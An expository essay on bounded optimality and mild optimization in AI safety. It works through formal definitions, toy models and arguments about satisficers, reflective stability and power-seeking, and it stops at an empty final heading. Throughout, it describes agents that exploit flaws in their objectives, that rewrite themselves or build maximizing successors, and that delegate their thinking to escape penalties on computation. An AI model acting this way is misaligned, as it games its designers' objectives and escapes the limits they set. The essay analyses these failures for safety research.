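# Whether bounded-optimal agents count as mild optimizers

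## Bounded optimality: the best program for a given machine

A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program its hardware can run. Among all the programs that fit the machine's memory and run at its speed, no other scores higher on average in the environments for which the designer built the agent. Computer scientists proposed bounded optimality as a standard of intelligence that a real computer can meet, to replace the older ideal of an agent that always takes the best possible action. In AI safety research, a mild optimizer is an agent that pursues its goal well enough and then stops, so that a flaw in the goal does little harm. A bounded-optimal agent also falls short of the ideal, because its machine has limited speed and memory. Whether that shortfall makes it mild depends on what the agent optimizes and when.

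Eric Horvitz, on his page *Bounded optimality*, traces the concept to a conference paper he gave in 1987. He used the term to mean optimizing a reasoning system's expected utility, given its hardware and the series of problems it will face. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, then formally defined the idea and constructed programs that satisfy the definition on some simple machines. Herbert Simon's older term "bounded rationality" is much looser, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, it now covers a wide range of accounts of effective behaviour that depart from perfect rationality. Under bounded optimality, the designer still maximizes, but over the programs that a given machine can run.

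### Agents, utility and expected utility

In this literature, an agent is anything that receives percepts (inputs from its surroundings) and responds with actions. A chess program's percepts are its opponent's moves and the state of the clock, and its actions are its own moves. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

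The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who is deciding whether to take an umbrella and assigns rain a probability of 0.6. Staying dry with the umbrella has utility 5, staying dry without it has 10, and getting wet has 0. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, since the walker stays dry whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so under expected utility theory, the walker should take the umbrella.

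The walker can do that sum in her head, and the theory does not count the effort, but most sums are harder. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagined a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage doubted that the theory could account for this cost without paradox.

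### Four notions of rationality

What, then, should a designer of artificial agents aim for? Russell and Subramanian compare four candidates.

A perfectly rational agent acts at every instant to maximize its expected utility, given what it has perceived so far. Choosing an action requires computation, which takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments.

Calculative rationality is the weaker property of eventually returning the choice that would have been right when deliberation began. AI research had in practice aimed at this, but the right choice can come too late to be useful. A calculatively rational chess program finds the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* similarly notes, in its chapter *Agent Design Space*, that there may be little use in spending ten minutes working out what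 was the best thing to do ten minutes ago.

An obvious fix is to optimize the thinking as well. For each decision, an agent with metalevel rationality finds the best combination of a computation and the action it leads to. I. J. Good called this "type II" rationality. A chess program of this kind would examine exactly the lines of play that lead to the best move it can find before time runs out. But choosing those lines is itself a computation, often a harder one than the chess problem, and full metalevel rationality assumes it takes no time. Simple approximations, such as rules that limit how far a chess program looks ahead, have worked well in practice, though without a theory behind them.

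The bounded-optimal program is the one that does best on a given machine, where all thinking, including thinking about what to think about, uses up the machine's time. Russell and Subramanian apply the standard to programs rather than to single actions or deliberations for a practical reason, which is that designers control programs. They note that their notion coincides with Good's for an agent built to make one decision in one situation. The two notions differ for an agent with a longer life, because a single program has to serve for every circumstance the agent meets.

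### The formal definition

The definition needs a short chain of terms. An *agent function*, f, maps every possible history of percepts to an action. It is an abstract table: it fixes what the agent does at each moment (including nothing, while it is still thinking) and leaves open how anything could compute this. An *environment*, E, consists of a set of states with a starting point, a rule by which actions change the state, and a filter that determines what the agent perceives. Putting f into E produces a history of states, effects(f, E), and the utility function U gives that history a number:

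V(f, E) = U(effects(f, E)).

The perfectly rational agent function is the one with the highest V among all agent functions. The trouble arises because this definition doesn't take the machine into account.

Russell and Subramanian therefore add a *machine*, M, which is a fixed interpreter that runs a program one time step at a time, updating its memory and putting out an action at each step. Each machine can run a finite set of programs, L_M. Running an *agent program* l from this set on M produces one agent function, Agent(l, M), and Feasible(M) is the set of all agent functions that can be produced this way. Feasibility is far stricter than computability, because some program on M must produce the right output at the right moment, not just eventually.

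The value of a program follows directly:

V(l, M, E) = U(effects(Agent(l, M), E)).

If the designer does not know which environment the agent will face, E stands for a collection of environments, and V for the average over them, weighted by their probabilities. A bounded-optimal agent is one that runs the program

l_opt = argmax of V(l, M, E) over all l in L_M,

where "argmax" means the item that attains the maximum.

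Chess shows why the definition has to include the machine. For an ordinary personal computer playing grandmasters under tournament rules, the perfectly rational agent function wins as many expected points as any sequence of moves could. A programmer can write code that searches every line of play to the end of the game and then selects the optimal move, but that code does not implement the perfectly rational function, because it runs out of time and loses while still calculating. Russell and Subramanian conclude that no possible program can play perfectly rationally, which means the function lies outside Feasible(M).

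A best program still exists. Suppose the computer has 8 megabytes of program memory, or 2^26 bits. It can then hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about twenty million digits. Only a small fraction of them play legal chess, but the set is finite, so at least one has the highest expected score, though nobody knows which. Russell (2017) says in the interview *Defining Intelligence* that this is why the idea attracted him. He wanted a definition of intelligence that necessarily has a solution, and a finite machine with a finite set of programs guarantees one.

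### Whose utility, and a maximum over what

Russell and Subramanian place the utility function outside the agent, where it defines the problem the designer has to solve. Some agent programs may represent the function explicitly, but the definition does not require them to. The best chess program for the 8-megabyte computer, for example, might not store a value for a tournament point. Calling an agent bounded-optimal therefore ranks its behaviour by an outside score and does not show what goals, if any, the program represents.

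The score U may also be the wrong one. We can call U the *stated objective*, since what a designer writes down can differ from what the designer wants. The definition takes U as given, so if U omits something that matters, l_opt is still the program that does best by U. Russell describes the general danger in *Defining Intelligence*, where he attributes the risk from AI to very competent machines with objectives whose solutions people turn out not to like, and compares it to the story of King Midas.

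It also matters for mildness that the argmax in the definition ranges over programs. A designer or a training process chooses the program at *design time*. At *run time*, the program need not maximize anything. It might search, consult a table or react by reflex, and no particular action has to be the best one available. An essay on bounded optimality published by Edge gives the example of someone who sees a pedestrian in the path of a car. Deciding to pull the pedestrian clear is worth little if the decision takes more than a few seconds, so a good agent needs a procedure that is fast enough, and such a procedure will sometimes err. Russell goes further and denies that "rational action" makes sense for a bounded system. He holds that one can ask only which configuration does best on average over the decisions it will face. He adds that many researchers now interpret apparent human irrationality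 as the mistakes of a program well designed for limited hardware.

Limits on a machine can change how an agent behaves as well as how well it performs. Russell and Subramanian cite a result from game theory about the Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. When unbounded players repeat the game for a fixed number of rounds, betrayal is the only equilibrium. Abraham Neyman showed that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are finite automata, simple machines with limited memory, and the number of internal states each has is less than exponential in the number of rounds. This result limits memory rather than speed. The cooperation depends on the particular game and the particular limit, though, and the general definition of l_opt does not favour restraint.

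### Three rules and a deadline

To prove results about actual programs, Russell and Subramanian use a much simpler setting than chess. The agent faces a series of separate episodes, each of which ends with a single action. Its machine has a set of decision rules. Each rule takes a known time to run and then recommends an action of known expected quality. An agent program is a sequence of these rules, and when time is up, the machine carries out the best recommendation so far. In their three-rule example, r1 has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, r2 has quality 0.5 and takes 5, and r3 has quality 0.7 and takes 7.

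They prove that when the deadline is known, the optimal program is a single rule, the one of highest quality that finishes in time. That rule is r1 for a deadline of 4 seconds, r2 for 6 seconds and r3 for 8 seconds. With 4 seconds, the agent settles for a quality of 0.2, less than a third of the best rule's, because any other rule would produce nothing by the deadline.

If each second of thought carries a fixed penalty, the best rule is the one with the highest quality after subtracting its total penalty. The quality of each of the three rules here happens to be 0.1 times its running time in seconds. At a penalty of 0.05 per second, r1, r2 and r3 have net values of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.35, so r3 is best. At any penalty above 0.1 per second, all three net values are negative, and r1 is best because its net value is closest to zero.

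When the deadline is random, running a sequence of rules can be worthwhile. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds, and a signal announces it. Running r1 and then r2 gives the agent a recommendation of quality 0.2 from second 2 and one of quality 0.5 from second 7. The expected value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Adding r3 at the end changes nothing, since it would finish at second 14. The table shows the same calculation for four programs, counting an episode without a recommendation as zero.

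| Program | Deadline 4 s | Deadline 6 s | Deadline 8 s | Random, 0–10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| r2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| r3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| r1, then r2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Under the random deadline, r2 alone ties with the sequence, so one machine may have several bounded-optimal programs, and they may behave differently. The sequence always has a result available after 2 seconds, while r2 alone has none until second 5, but the definition of bounded optimality does not rank one above the other.

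The best program also depends on the machine's speed, so a ranking of programs means little without a fixed computational budget. If the machine were twice as fast, r3 would finish in 3.5 seconds, and the 4-second deadline that selected the weakest rule would select the strongest. In *From Grind to Grasp*, a study of how performance depends on computational work, Sunehag (2026) makes the related observation that one chess engine may play better when computation is scarce, while another gains more from a larger budget.

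### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian tried their method on a simulated mail-sorting machine. The machine reads the postal code on each letter and sends it to a bin. A correct bin earns utility 1 and a wrong bin earns 0. The machine can also send a letter to a reject bin, which is at least as good as misrouting it. The deadline for each letter is the arrival of the next one.

The rules in this case are neural networks that read the code, and slower networks read better. For a network that runs for time t the simulation assumes an accuracy of 1 − e^(−0.9t), a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. There were 40 such networks, with running times from 1 to 40. Letters arrived at random intervals, and the average interval varied from one trial to the next. The comparison covered four kinds of program:

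- the bounded-optimal sequence of networks;
- the best single network;
- the network whose running time equals the average interval between letters, which the paper calls the 50% rule;
- the network that finishes before the next letter in 90% of cases.

The last three started with an instant "reject" as a fallback, which the optimal sequence includes automatically. The score, measured in utility per second, combined accuracy, the share of rejected letters and speed.

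The best sequence and the best single network both peaked at about six letters a minute, where the sequence was ahead by about 7%, using no extra computing power. The sequence rejects fewer letters because it runs a quick network first, so the machine already has a usable reading if the next letter comes early and interrupts the slower network. Of the two rules of thumb, the 90% rule did poorly when letters came fast but caught up with the best single network when they came slowly, and the 50% rule was competitive only at the fastest rates. A further test kept the average interval between letters at 20 seconds but widened the spread. As the spread grew, the sequence's performance hardly changed and its lead over the best single network increased.

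The 7% figure relies on an assumed accuracy curve, so it illustrates what such a design can gain and is not a measurement from a real sorting office. The program is also optimal only among sequences drawn from those 40 networks, and a program of a different form might do better on the same chip. Horvitz makes the general point in *Bounded optimality* that each choice of constraints on how a designer may build the system defines its own class of bounded optimality. The sorter does show how little of the utility function a program needs at run time. If the sequence runs from the worst network to the best, the latest reading is always the best so far, and the machine could act on it without storing a penalty for misrouted letters. The choice of sequence would already reflect the trade-off between errors and rejections.

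### Asymptotic bounded optimality

Exact optimality may be too strict a standard to allow many general results, and Russell and Subramanian thought it likely to be difficult to achieve over a larger space of programs than their simple sequences of rules. They therefore offered a weaker standard on the model of complexity theory, where computer scientists compare algorithms by how their running time grows and ignore constant factors. A program l is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there is some constant k such that l, running on a machine k times faster (or with k times more memory), does at least as well as any rival on the original machine. In the version for average performance the condition is

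V(l, kM, E) ≥ V(l′, M, E) for every program l′ that M can run.

A second version compares worst cases and requires the inequality to hold only for environments above a certain complexity. In either version, a program that qualifies has a sound design and needs only more speed or memory. They would accept any k that is not enormous.

The relaxation lets a designer build one program for many kinds of time pressure by running the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, one after another. With the three rules, this sequence uses nothing for the 1-second deadline, r1 for the 2- and 4-second deadlines, and r3 for the 8-second deadline. On a machine four times faster, it produces a recommendation of quality 0.2 after half a second and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. At every moment it is at least as good as r1 followed by r2 on the slower machine, which reaches 0.5 only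 after 7 seconds. The program acts when it receives a signal at the deadline. If there is no signal, the designer must supply an "aspiration level" at which the program may stop.

Russell and Subramanian conjectured that asymptotically optimal designs should stay stable over fairly wide variations in the machine's speed and size. They excluded computers so small that minor changes alter the best design, and computers powerful enough to compute the classically optimal decision outright.

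## Mild optimization and its four requirements

The best program for a machine is the one that scores highest on the stated objective, which usually leaves something out. Suppose the designer of the mail-sorting machine scores it on correct bins per second, lets the program set the speed of the belt, and forgets to count torn letters. A program selected for a high score will run the belt as fast as it can read the letters, and some letters will tear. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) quotes Stuart Russell's point that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of them.

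Greater capability can make this worse. Taylor and colleagues consider a program that learns to play video games, with the game score as its reward. If it becomes capable enough to find a glitch that produces very high scores, it will use the glitch instead of playing the game as its programmers intended. Such behaviour is an *exploit*, meaning that it scores high on the stated objective but is bad by the designer's real aims. Designers can respond by improving the objective, or by building systems that do little harm when the objective is wrong. Mild optimization is an example of the second approach.

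### Two statements of the idea

Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of an advanced AI whose job is to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer stops once the car is painted, while a hard optimizer keeps working to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score and may eventually fill galaxies with pink cars.

Taylor and colleagues start with a system that uses every resource and trick it has to make as many paperclips as physically possible. Asking for only 1,000 may not solve the problem, because the system may then use everything it has to make sure that there are 1,000 and that its sensors have no faults. The researchers want a system that will probably do its job reasonably well, and that settles for a moderately clever plan instead of looking for the cleverest one.

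Both statements are informal. Taylor and colleagues called the field wide open, partly because it was unclear how to measure optimization, and without a measure nobody can penalize a system for optimizing too hard.

### The four requirements

Neither text sets out a test, but together they imply four requirements. The plainest is that a mild optimizer stops trying to improve a result once it is good enough. A painting robot meets this requirement if it paints the car, checks it once and switches itself off. The system with 1,000 paperclips fails because it keeps counting them after it has finished the job.

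A system can stop promptly and still do great harm if its plan exploits a flaw in the objective. Arbital grants that a mild optimizer might hit on a lazy solution that happened to turn the galaxies into pink cars. Mildness therefore also requires little *optimization pressure* on such flaws. Optimization pressure is how strongly a selection method favours high-scoring plans, and the stronger it is, the more likely the chosen plan is to owe its score to a flaw. Taylor and colleagues propose testing for this in games like the Atari classics, with glitches that a player can reach only by a particularly clever sequence of actions. A program passes if it scores well without using the glitches. A program that finds a glitch, collects the maximum score and quits fails the test, even though it stopped promptly.

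Arbital also requires a mildness parameter, a setting for how hard the agent tries. Designers need this setting because some jobs take more effort than others. Chess programs made for human opponents have one, since their makers limit how deeply the program searches to keep the game enjoyable. A program fails this requirement if its strength is an unplanned result of training and its owner can't adjust it.

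Finally, the agent has to stay mild. An agent might find that the easiest way to get a car painted is to build a second AI that optimizes as hard as it can. Arbital compares this to a very intelligent person who gets lazy and builds an AI to do the work. The first agent makes little effort, but a maximizer now controls the painting. An agent with a given mildness setting could meet this requirement if any AI it builds has the same setting.

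### Low impact and capped utility

Writing restraint into the objective, for example by penalizing side effects, does not limit how hard an agent tries to meet that objective. An agent with a low-impact objective tries to paint the car while changing little else, but it may pursue that aim to an extreme. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that builds a house under a penalty for its effects on the world. The owner's life in the new house counts as an effect, so the system can improve its score by keeping the owner out. Arbital calls for both low impact and mildness, because a mild optimizer is less likely to break an impact measure that has a subtle flaw.

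Another idea is to cap the utility function, for example by setting utility to 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Further pink cars then add no utility, but the agent still has a reason to paint them, because it can never be certain that the first car is pink. Its expected utility equals the probability that at least one car is pink, so it prefers any plan that raises that probability. Suppose that each car the agent paints has an independent chance of one in a thousand of not being pink. One car then gives an expected utility of 0.999, two give 0.999999 and three give 0.999999999. Each new car removes 99.9% of the remaining doubt, so some doubt always remains. More generally, according to Arbital, if for every prospect there is a better one that takes one more erg of energy, the agent will use up all the energy it can get.

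The argument assumes that the agent can always become more certain and that doing so is always worth the resources. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, repeats the argument for an agent making ten paperclips, but also mentions preferences that weaken it. Short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil make large investments less valuable than direct work on the task.

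### Satisficers

A *satisficer* accepts any option whose value reaches a set threshold. The term comes from Herbert Simon, and Bostrom suggested satisficing as a design for safer AI. A car-painting satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 may implement any plan with at least that expected utility, so it may stop early, unlike a maximizer. But it may also choose a plan with an expected utility of 0.99999999, so the rule allows mild optimization but doesn't require it.

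A satisficer's behavior depends on the order in which it considers its options. Taylor and colleagues imagine a clever system that has to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability. There is no problem if it considers easy strategies first, but if it first considers making as many paperclips as physically possible, it will choose that strategy, because it also meets the threshold. Bostrom acknowledged this flaw.

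The threshold can also let through gambles that almost always fail. A reader's comment on Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) describes a satisficer that needs an expected yield of 9 paperclips. A gamble with a 10^−100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips has an expected yield of 10, so the satisficer may take it. The reader preferred to cap the count at 9 before taking the average, which makes the gamble almost worthless. But an agent that maximizes a capped count has the pink car problem again, because it can always raise the probability of reaching the cap.

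A threshold also does not remove the tendency of maximizers to keep their options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this tendency with Pac-Man, where moving one way ends in death by a ghost and moving the other way leaves both a cherry and an apple within reach. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. A maximizer avoids the ghost in four of the six, because two of the three outcomes lie on the other side. Turner and Tadepalli prove that similar tendencies hold for many other ways of choosing, provided that a change in the agent's settings can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger.

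Suppose a satisficer picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5. It always avoids death in the two of the six assignments where death is worth 0, and avoids it half the time in the other four. On average it survives two-thirds of the time, as often as the maximizer. This average is over possible objectives, so it doesn't predict what an agent with one particular objective will do, but it gives no reason to expect satisficing to weaken the tendency.

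### Why a satisficer may become a maximizer

In the essay itself, Armstrong argued that a satisficer able to rewrite itself has a very easy way to reach its threshold. Writing E for the expected value,

E(U, if there is an agent maximizing U) ≥ E(U, if there is an agent satisficing U).

The inequality holds because a maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected U, while a satisficer sometimes takes a different one. Armstrong sets aside the special case in which other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers. A satisficer that has a strategy for reaching its threshold can also reach it by turning itself into a maximizer, which would carry out that strategy or a better one. Rewriting itself is easier when the strategy is complicated and the rewriting is simple.

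Readers objected that a satisficer already above its threshold gains nothing by becoming a maximizer. They were right that the inequality shows only that the satisficer may become a maximizer, not that it must. A commenter called BruceyB then supplied a case in which it must. A contestant with a threshold of 9 paperclips enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she declines those, 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected number before the toss is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximizer she would hold out for 10, so her expected number would be 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9. She can therefore reach her threshold only by rewriting herself as a maximizer.

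Another reader pointed out in reply that an agent that chooses its whole strategy in advance could plan to decline the 9. Such an agent doesn't need to rewrite itself, but in this game it already behaves like a maximizer.

### Reflective consistency and reflective stability

According to an entry on the Alignment Forum, an agent's way of choosing is *reflectively consistent* if the agent can approve building agents that choose in a similar way. *Reflective stability* is stronger, because the agent approves only replacements that choose in a similar way. Arbital's *Reflective stability* gives the example of a paperclip maximizer, which tries to build only other paperclip maximizers. Stability doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but a mild agent still needs it because, as Abram Demski argues in *Understanding Trust*, designers of highly intelligent systems have to ensure both that a system starts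 out with its safeguards and that it will have no motive to remove them.

Arbital classes satisficers as consistent but unstable. *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2017) argues that they are not even consistent, because a satisficer will sometimes prefer to become a maximizer. The game show helps to explain the disagreement, since the contestant could have stayed as she was with a threshold of 8, because 8.5 is enough, but not with a threshold of 9. Whether satisficers are consistent depends on whether the definition requires approval in some situations or in all of them.

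Taking away an agent's ability to rewrite its own code would not be enough to ensure mild optimization. According to Arbital, at many steps inside a program, taking the highest-ranking option is just as easy as taking a random high-ranking one. Even installing a thermostat forces one part of the agent's surroundings towards a particular temperature. Arbital allows an exception if every step runs locally on fixed, known algorithms that satisfice and never maximize, and the agent sets up nothing in its surroundings more complicated than a pocket calculator.

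Armstrong also looked for agents that would not turn into maximizers. An ordinary satisficer has a lower bound on expected utility, and he added an upper one. A maximizer might overshoot the upper bound, so in general the agent will not become one. In *Agents that don't become maximisers*, also from 2017, he explains that the weakness of such designs is that the agent can mix an extreme plan with deliberate inefficiency. If the bounds were 0.8 and 0.95, it could carry out an extreme plan worth 1 with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise do nothing, for an expected utility of 0.9. Later research on aspiration-based agents, introduced in *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs*, begins with the similar goal of making the expected value of some variable equal to a given target.

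### The search for an "other-izer"

Arbital's *Other-izing* describes the general problem as finding a decision rule suited to agents with limited computing power, other than maximizing, satisficing and similar rules. The rule should be at least reflectively consistent, and preferably reflectively stable. *Mild optimization* adds that the strength of optimization should preferably be adjustable.

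A bounded agent can't maximize over every possible action. It can satisfice, but satisficing is unstable and can be wasteful. If policy X has an expected utility of 0.98 and the threshold is 0.95, the agent may follow X with 97% probability and a worthless policy Y the rest of the time. Arbital remarks that people would be fairly disturbed to find an otherwise well-designed AI doing this.

A *meliorizer* keeps a current policy and replaces it only with a policy of higher expected utility. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, gives a formal version. The agent has a fallback policy. One component searches for an action together with a proof that, given the latest observation, the action does at least as well in expectation as the fallback. Another component checks the proof, and the agent takes the action only if the proof is valid. Soares shows that such an agent can approve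 a successor of the same kind if it can prove four things:

- the successor will depart from its own fallback only on the strength of a proof;
- the successor's fallback is at least as good as the agent's own;
- the successor's proof system is sound;
- the successor will actually run the program that the agent gives it.

Meliorizing can therefore be reflectively consistent. According to Arbital, however, it may not be stable, because becoming a maximizer might have higher expected utility than remaining a meliorizer. A meliorizer also has no stopping point, since it accepts any improvement it can find, however small.

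Bounded optimality avoids some of these faults, though it is not among the rules Arbital discusses. The maximum is taken over programs, so the agent does not have to evaluate every action. It also would not waste utility as the satisficer with policy Y does, provided the machine can run a program that avoids the waste, because that program would score higher.

Its stability is harder to judge. An earlier proof showed that the option to self-modify is harmless for perfectly rational agents, but *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that this result fails for bounded ones. Bounded optimality partly addresses the problem, because a program's score includes the consequences of any rewriting it does. If a rewrite lowered the average score, a program that skipped it would rank higher, again provided that it fits the machine.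 But this protects only the score, so if building a maximizer raises the score by more than any alternative, the best program builds one. The definition also contains no threshold or mildness setting, and the closest thing to one is the size and speed of the machine.

### Systems that are mild because they are weak

In 2016, Taylor and colleagues called many of the AI systems of the time "mild optimizers" simply because they lacked resources and capabilities. AI systems are far more capable now, but the question remains whether a system counts as mild if only its limits keep it from optimizing harder.

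There is a good case that bounded-optimal agents count as mild optimizers. Mildness is supposed to prevent harm from flawed objectives, and a glitch that a program cannot find does no harm. Some of Taylor and colleagues' examples of mildness in practice are also cases of deliberate weakness, such as game makers restricting search depth, or researchers stopping a training run early because a model that fits its training data too closely does worse on new data. Taylor and colleagues even suggest that if designers could build systems that don't modify themselves or outsource computation to their environment, they might only need to tune a system's capabilities until it can achieve no more than good-enough results.

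The same paper gives reasons not to count bounded-optimal agents as mild optimizers. It considers any solution that depends on a system's inability to come up with a particular strategy unsatisfactory in the long term, because the solution will stop working as systems improve. It favors a penalty on intelligence that makes a system reach its goal quickly and with little waste, rather than one that merely makes the system less intelligent. Weakness is also unreliable protection in the short term when some exploits are easy to find. The paper cites a fairly weak game-playing learner that had already found loopholes.

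Whether a bounded-optimal agent counts as a mild optimizer depends on the requirement. For example, a chess program that searches as deeply as a slow processor allows fails the requirement of stopping, because it keeps looking for a better move until time runs out. It puts no pressure on flaws beyond its search, but full pressure on those within reach. Its strength is adjustable if the owner can change the search depth or the processor. It stays weak only as long as nobody, including the program itself, gives it access to a faster machine.

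A bounded-optimal agent has less of this protection than most weak systems. An ordinary program may use its machine badly and miss exploits that a better program for the same machine would find. But if any program that fits the machine can use an exploit to get a high average score, the bounded-optimal program must score at least as high, by that exploit or by some other means.

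## Stopping early because thinking is costly

The slow chess program searches until its time runs out because unused time adds nothing to its score. Under a tournament clock, a program can use minutes saved on one move for later moves, so the best program would often move sooner. Many other tasks also give an agent reason to stop early, because computation uses electricity and delays the agent's next decision. In such tasks, a program with the highest possible score stops searching once the likely improvement is worth less than the time or electricity needed to find it. This is the strongest argument for counting bounded-optimal agents as mild optimizers, because the agent seems to meet the first requirement, stopping when the result is good enough, without being given a rule for stopping.

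### The ticket machine

*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (Kinniment, 2022) makes this argument with an imaginary slot machine. (An embedded agent is one whose thinking is a physical process inside the world it acts on, so its goals can refer to that process.) For a fixed price, the machine prints a ticket with a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The player can buy as many tickets as she likes but can cash in only the highest.

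Suppose her best ticket so far shows z, and each ticket costs c. The next ticket beats z with probability 1 − z, and when it does, it beats it by (1 − z)/2 on average. The expected gain from one more ticket is therefore (1 − z)²/2, and she should stop when this has fallen to the price:

(1 − z)²/2 = c, or z = 1 − √(2c).

She only has to consider whether the next ticket is worth its price. Her best ticket so far never gets worse, so once the next ticket isn't worth buying, no later one will be.

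If c is 0.02, the threshold is 0.8. One ticket in five reaches it, so she buys about five. On average she cashes in a ticket worth 0.9 after spending 0.1, for a net gain of 0.8. If a ticket costs more than 0.5, she shouldn't buy any.

An agent searching for a plan faces a similar problem, with plans instead of tickets and computation instead of money. If its utility function penalizes search, it does best to accept the first plan above a threshold. It then behaves like a satisficer while maximizing expected utility overall. Kinniment suggests that such an agent, unlike an ordinary satisficer, might be reflectively stable by default, because it is already a maximizer and has no reason to turn itself into one.

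An agent that pays for its computation may even switch itself off. Kinniment imagines such an agent solving a series of increasingly hard puzzles. After checking its answers a few times, the agent would spend more on further computation than it could gain. Shutting down may then be its best option, much as the mild painting robot switches itself off after one check.

Kinniment calls these arguments rough and exploratory. The model assumes that the agent knows how good plans tend to be and that the designer has perfectly specified the penalty for thinking. In a real system it would be hard to penalize choosing a plan without also penalizing carrying it out, so the penalty would favour plans that need little computation to execute. The agent might also avoid the penalty by delegating its thinking to another machine.

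Even in the simple model, the threshold depends on the stakes. If the machine multiplies every payoff by 100 and still charges 0.02 per ticket, the price falls to 0.0002 of the largest payoff. The player follows the same rule as before, but her threshold rises to 0.98 of the maximum, and she buys about 50 tickets.

### An exploit among the tickets

We can now add a flaw to the objective. Let one ticket in a hundred be an exploit, which scores 1 but is worth nothing to the designer. The agent sees only the score and treats the exploit as an excellent ticket. The expected gain from one more ticket is now

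0.99 × (1 − z)²/2 + 0.01 × (1 − z),

and the agent again stops when this equals c. At a price of 0.02 the threshold is 0.81, slightly higher than before, because the exploit gives the agent one more reason to keep looking. About 20% of tickets are good enough to end the search. Exploits are 1% of all tickets, so the agent ends up with one about 5% of the time.

With payoffs 100 times larger, only about 2.2% of tickets are good enough, and exploits make up 45% of those. The table adds a third case, with payoffs another 100 times larger. Amounts are shares of the largest payoff, and the last column subtracts the cost of the search.

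| Price of a ticket | Threshold | Average number of tickets | Chance of ending with the exploit | Average value to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.81 | 5 | 5% | 0.76 |
| 0.0002 | 0.988 | 45 | 45% | 0.54 |
| 0.000002 | 0.9998 | 98 | 98% | 0.02 |

In this model, the agent's average score after paying for its tickets equals its threshold. As the relative price falls, the score therefore rises towards 1, while the designer gets a shrinking share of what was available.

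Stopping early protects better when exploits are rarer. If only one ticket in 10,000 were an exploit, the agent in the middle row would end up with it about 0.5% of the time. But how long the agent searches depends on the effort of thinking relative to the stakes, not on how common exploits are. It therefore searches longest when the stakes are high, which is often when a designer would most want it to be careful.

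*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that optimization needs a principled limit because errors in specifying and estimating an objective make what a model learns to pursue differ from what developers intend. A limit justified this way would still be needed if computation became cheaper.

### Charging for time

If the world doesn't charge enough for thinking, a designer can add a charge to the objective. One option is a time penalty. The agent chooses a finishing time T and maximizes

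U(T) − λT,

where U(T) measures how well it has done the task by then and λ is a charge per hour, set by the designer. If U runs from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.01, the agent never works for more than 100 hours, because after that the charge exceeds anything it could gain.

A time penalty can solve the pink car problem, in which an agent with a capped utility function keeps painting cars to make it slightly more likely that at least one is pink. Suppose each car takes an hour, the penalty λ is 0.01 per hour and, as before, each car has a one in a thousand chance of not being pink. The first car adds 0.999 to expected utility, which is more than the penalty. The second would add only 0.000999, which is less, so the agent stops after one. If λ were 0.0001, it would paint a second car but not a third.

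The time penalty also gives the designer something close to a mildness setting, but it limits only how long the agent works. The agent still looks for the best combination of plan and finishing time, and it has a new reason to hurry. If it could finish sooner by taking over every paint shop in town, the penalty would favour doing so. Developers of language models already use a similar penalty. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* applies a small penalty to each token, the unit of text in which a model writes, to encourage shorter reasoning.

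### Aspiration levels

Russell and Subramanian derive a stopping threshold differently. They describe a "universal" program for many kinds of time pressure. If no signal marks the deadline, this program needs an aspiration level, which is the recommendation quality at which it stops. The designer sets the level by taking the program that would be optimal for the actual cost of time and noting the quality of its recommendation when it acts. The universal program then stops at the first recommendation that is at least as good. Russell and Subramanian prove that with a suitable level the universal program is asymptotically bounded-optimal, provided that the value of an answer changes with time in a known way.

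In the example with three decision rules, the aspiration level depends on the time penalty. At a penalty of 0.05 per second, r3 is best, so the aspiration level is 0.7, and the universal program passes over r1's recommendation and waits for r3's. At 0.12 per second, r1 is best and the level is 0.2, so the same program stops as soon as r1 finishes.

Herbert Simon's satisficing designs also deliberate until they reach a preset aspiration level. Russell and Subramanian note that the best level could be calculated for some problems, but only with the rest of the agent's design held fixed. Their own program also stops at "good enough", but they define "good enough" by calculating what is optimal. A designer could choose a lower level to make the program milder, but the proof would no longer apply.

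### One sample may be enough

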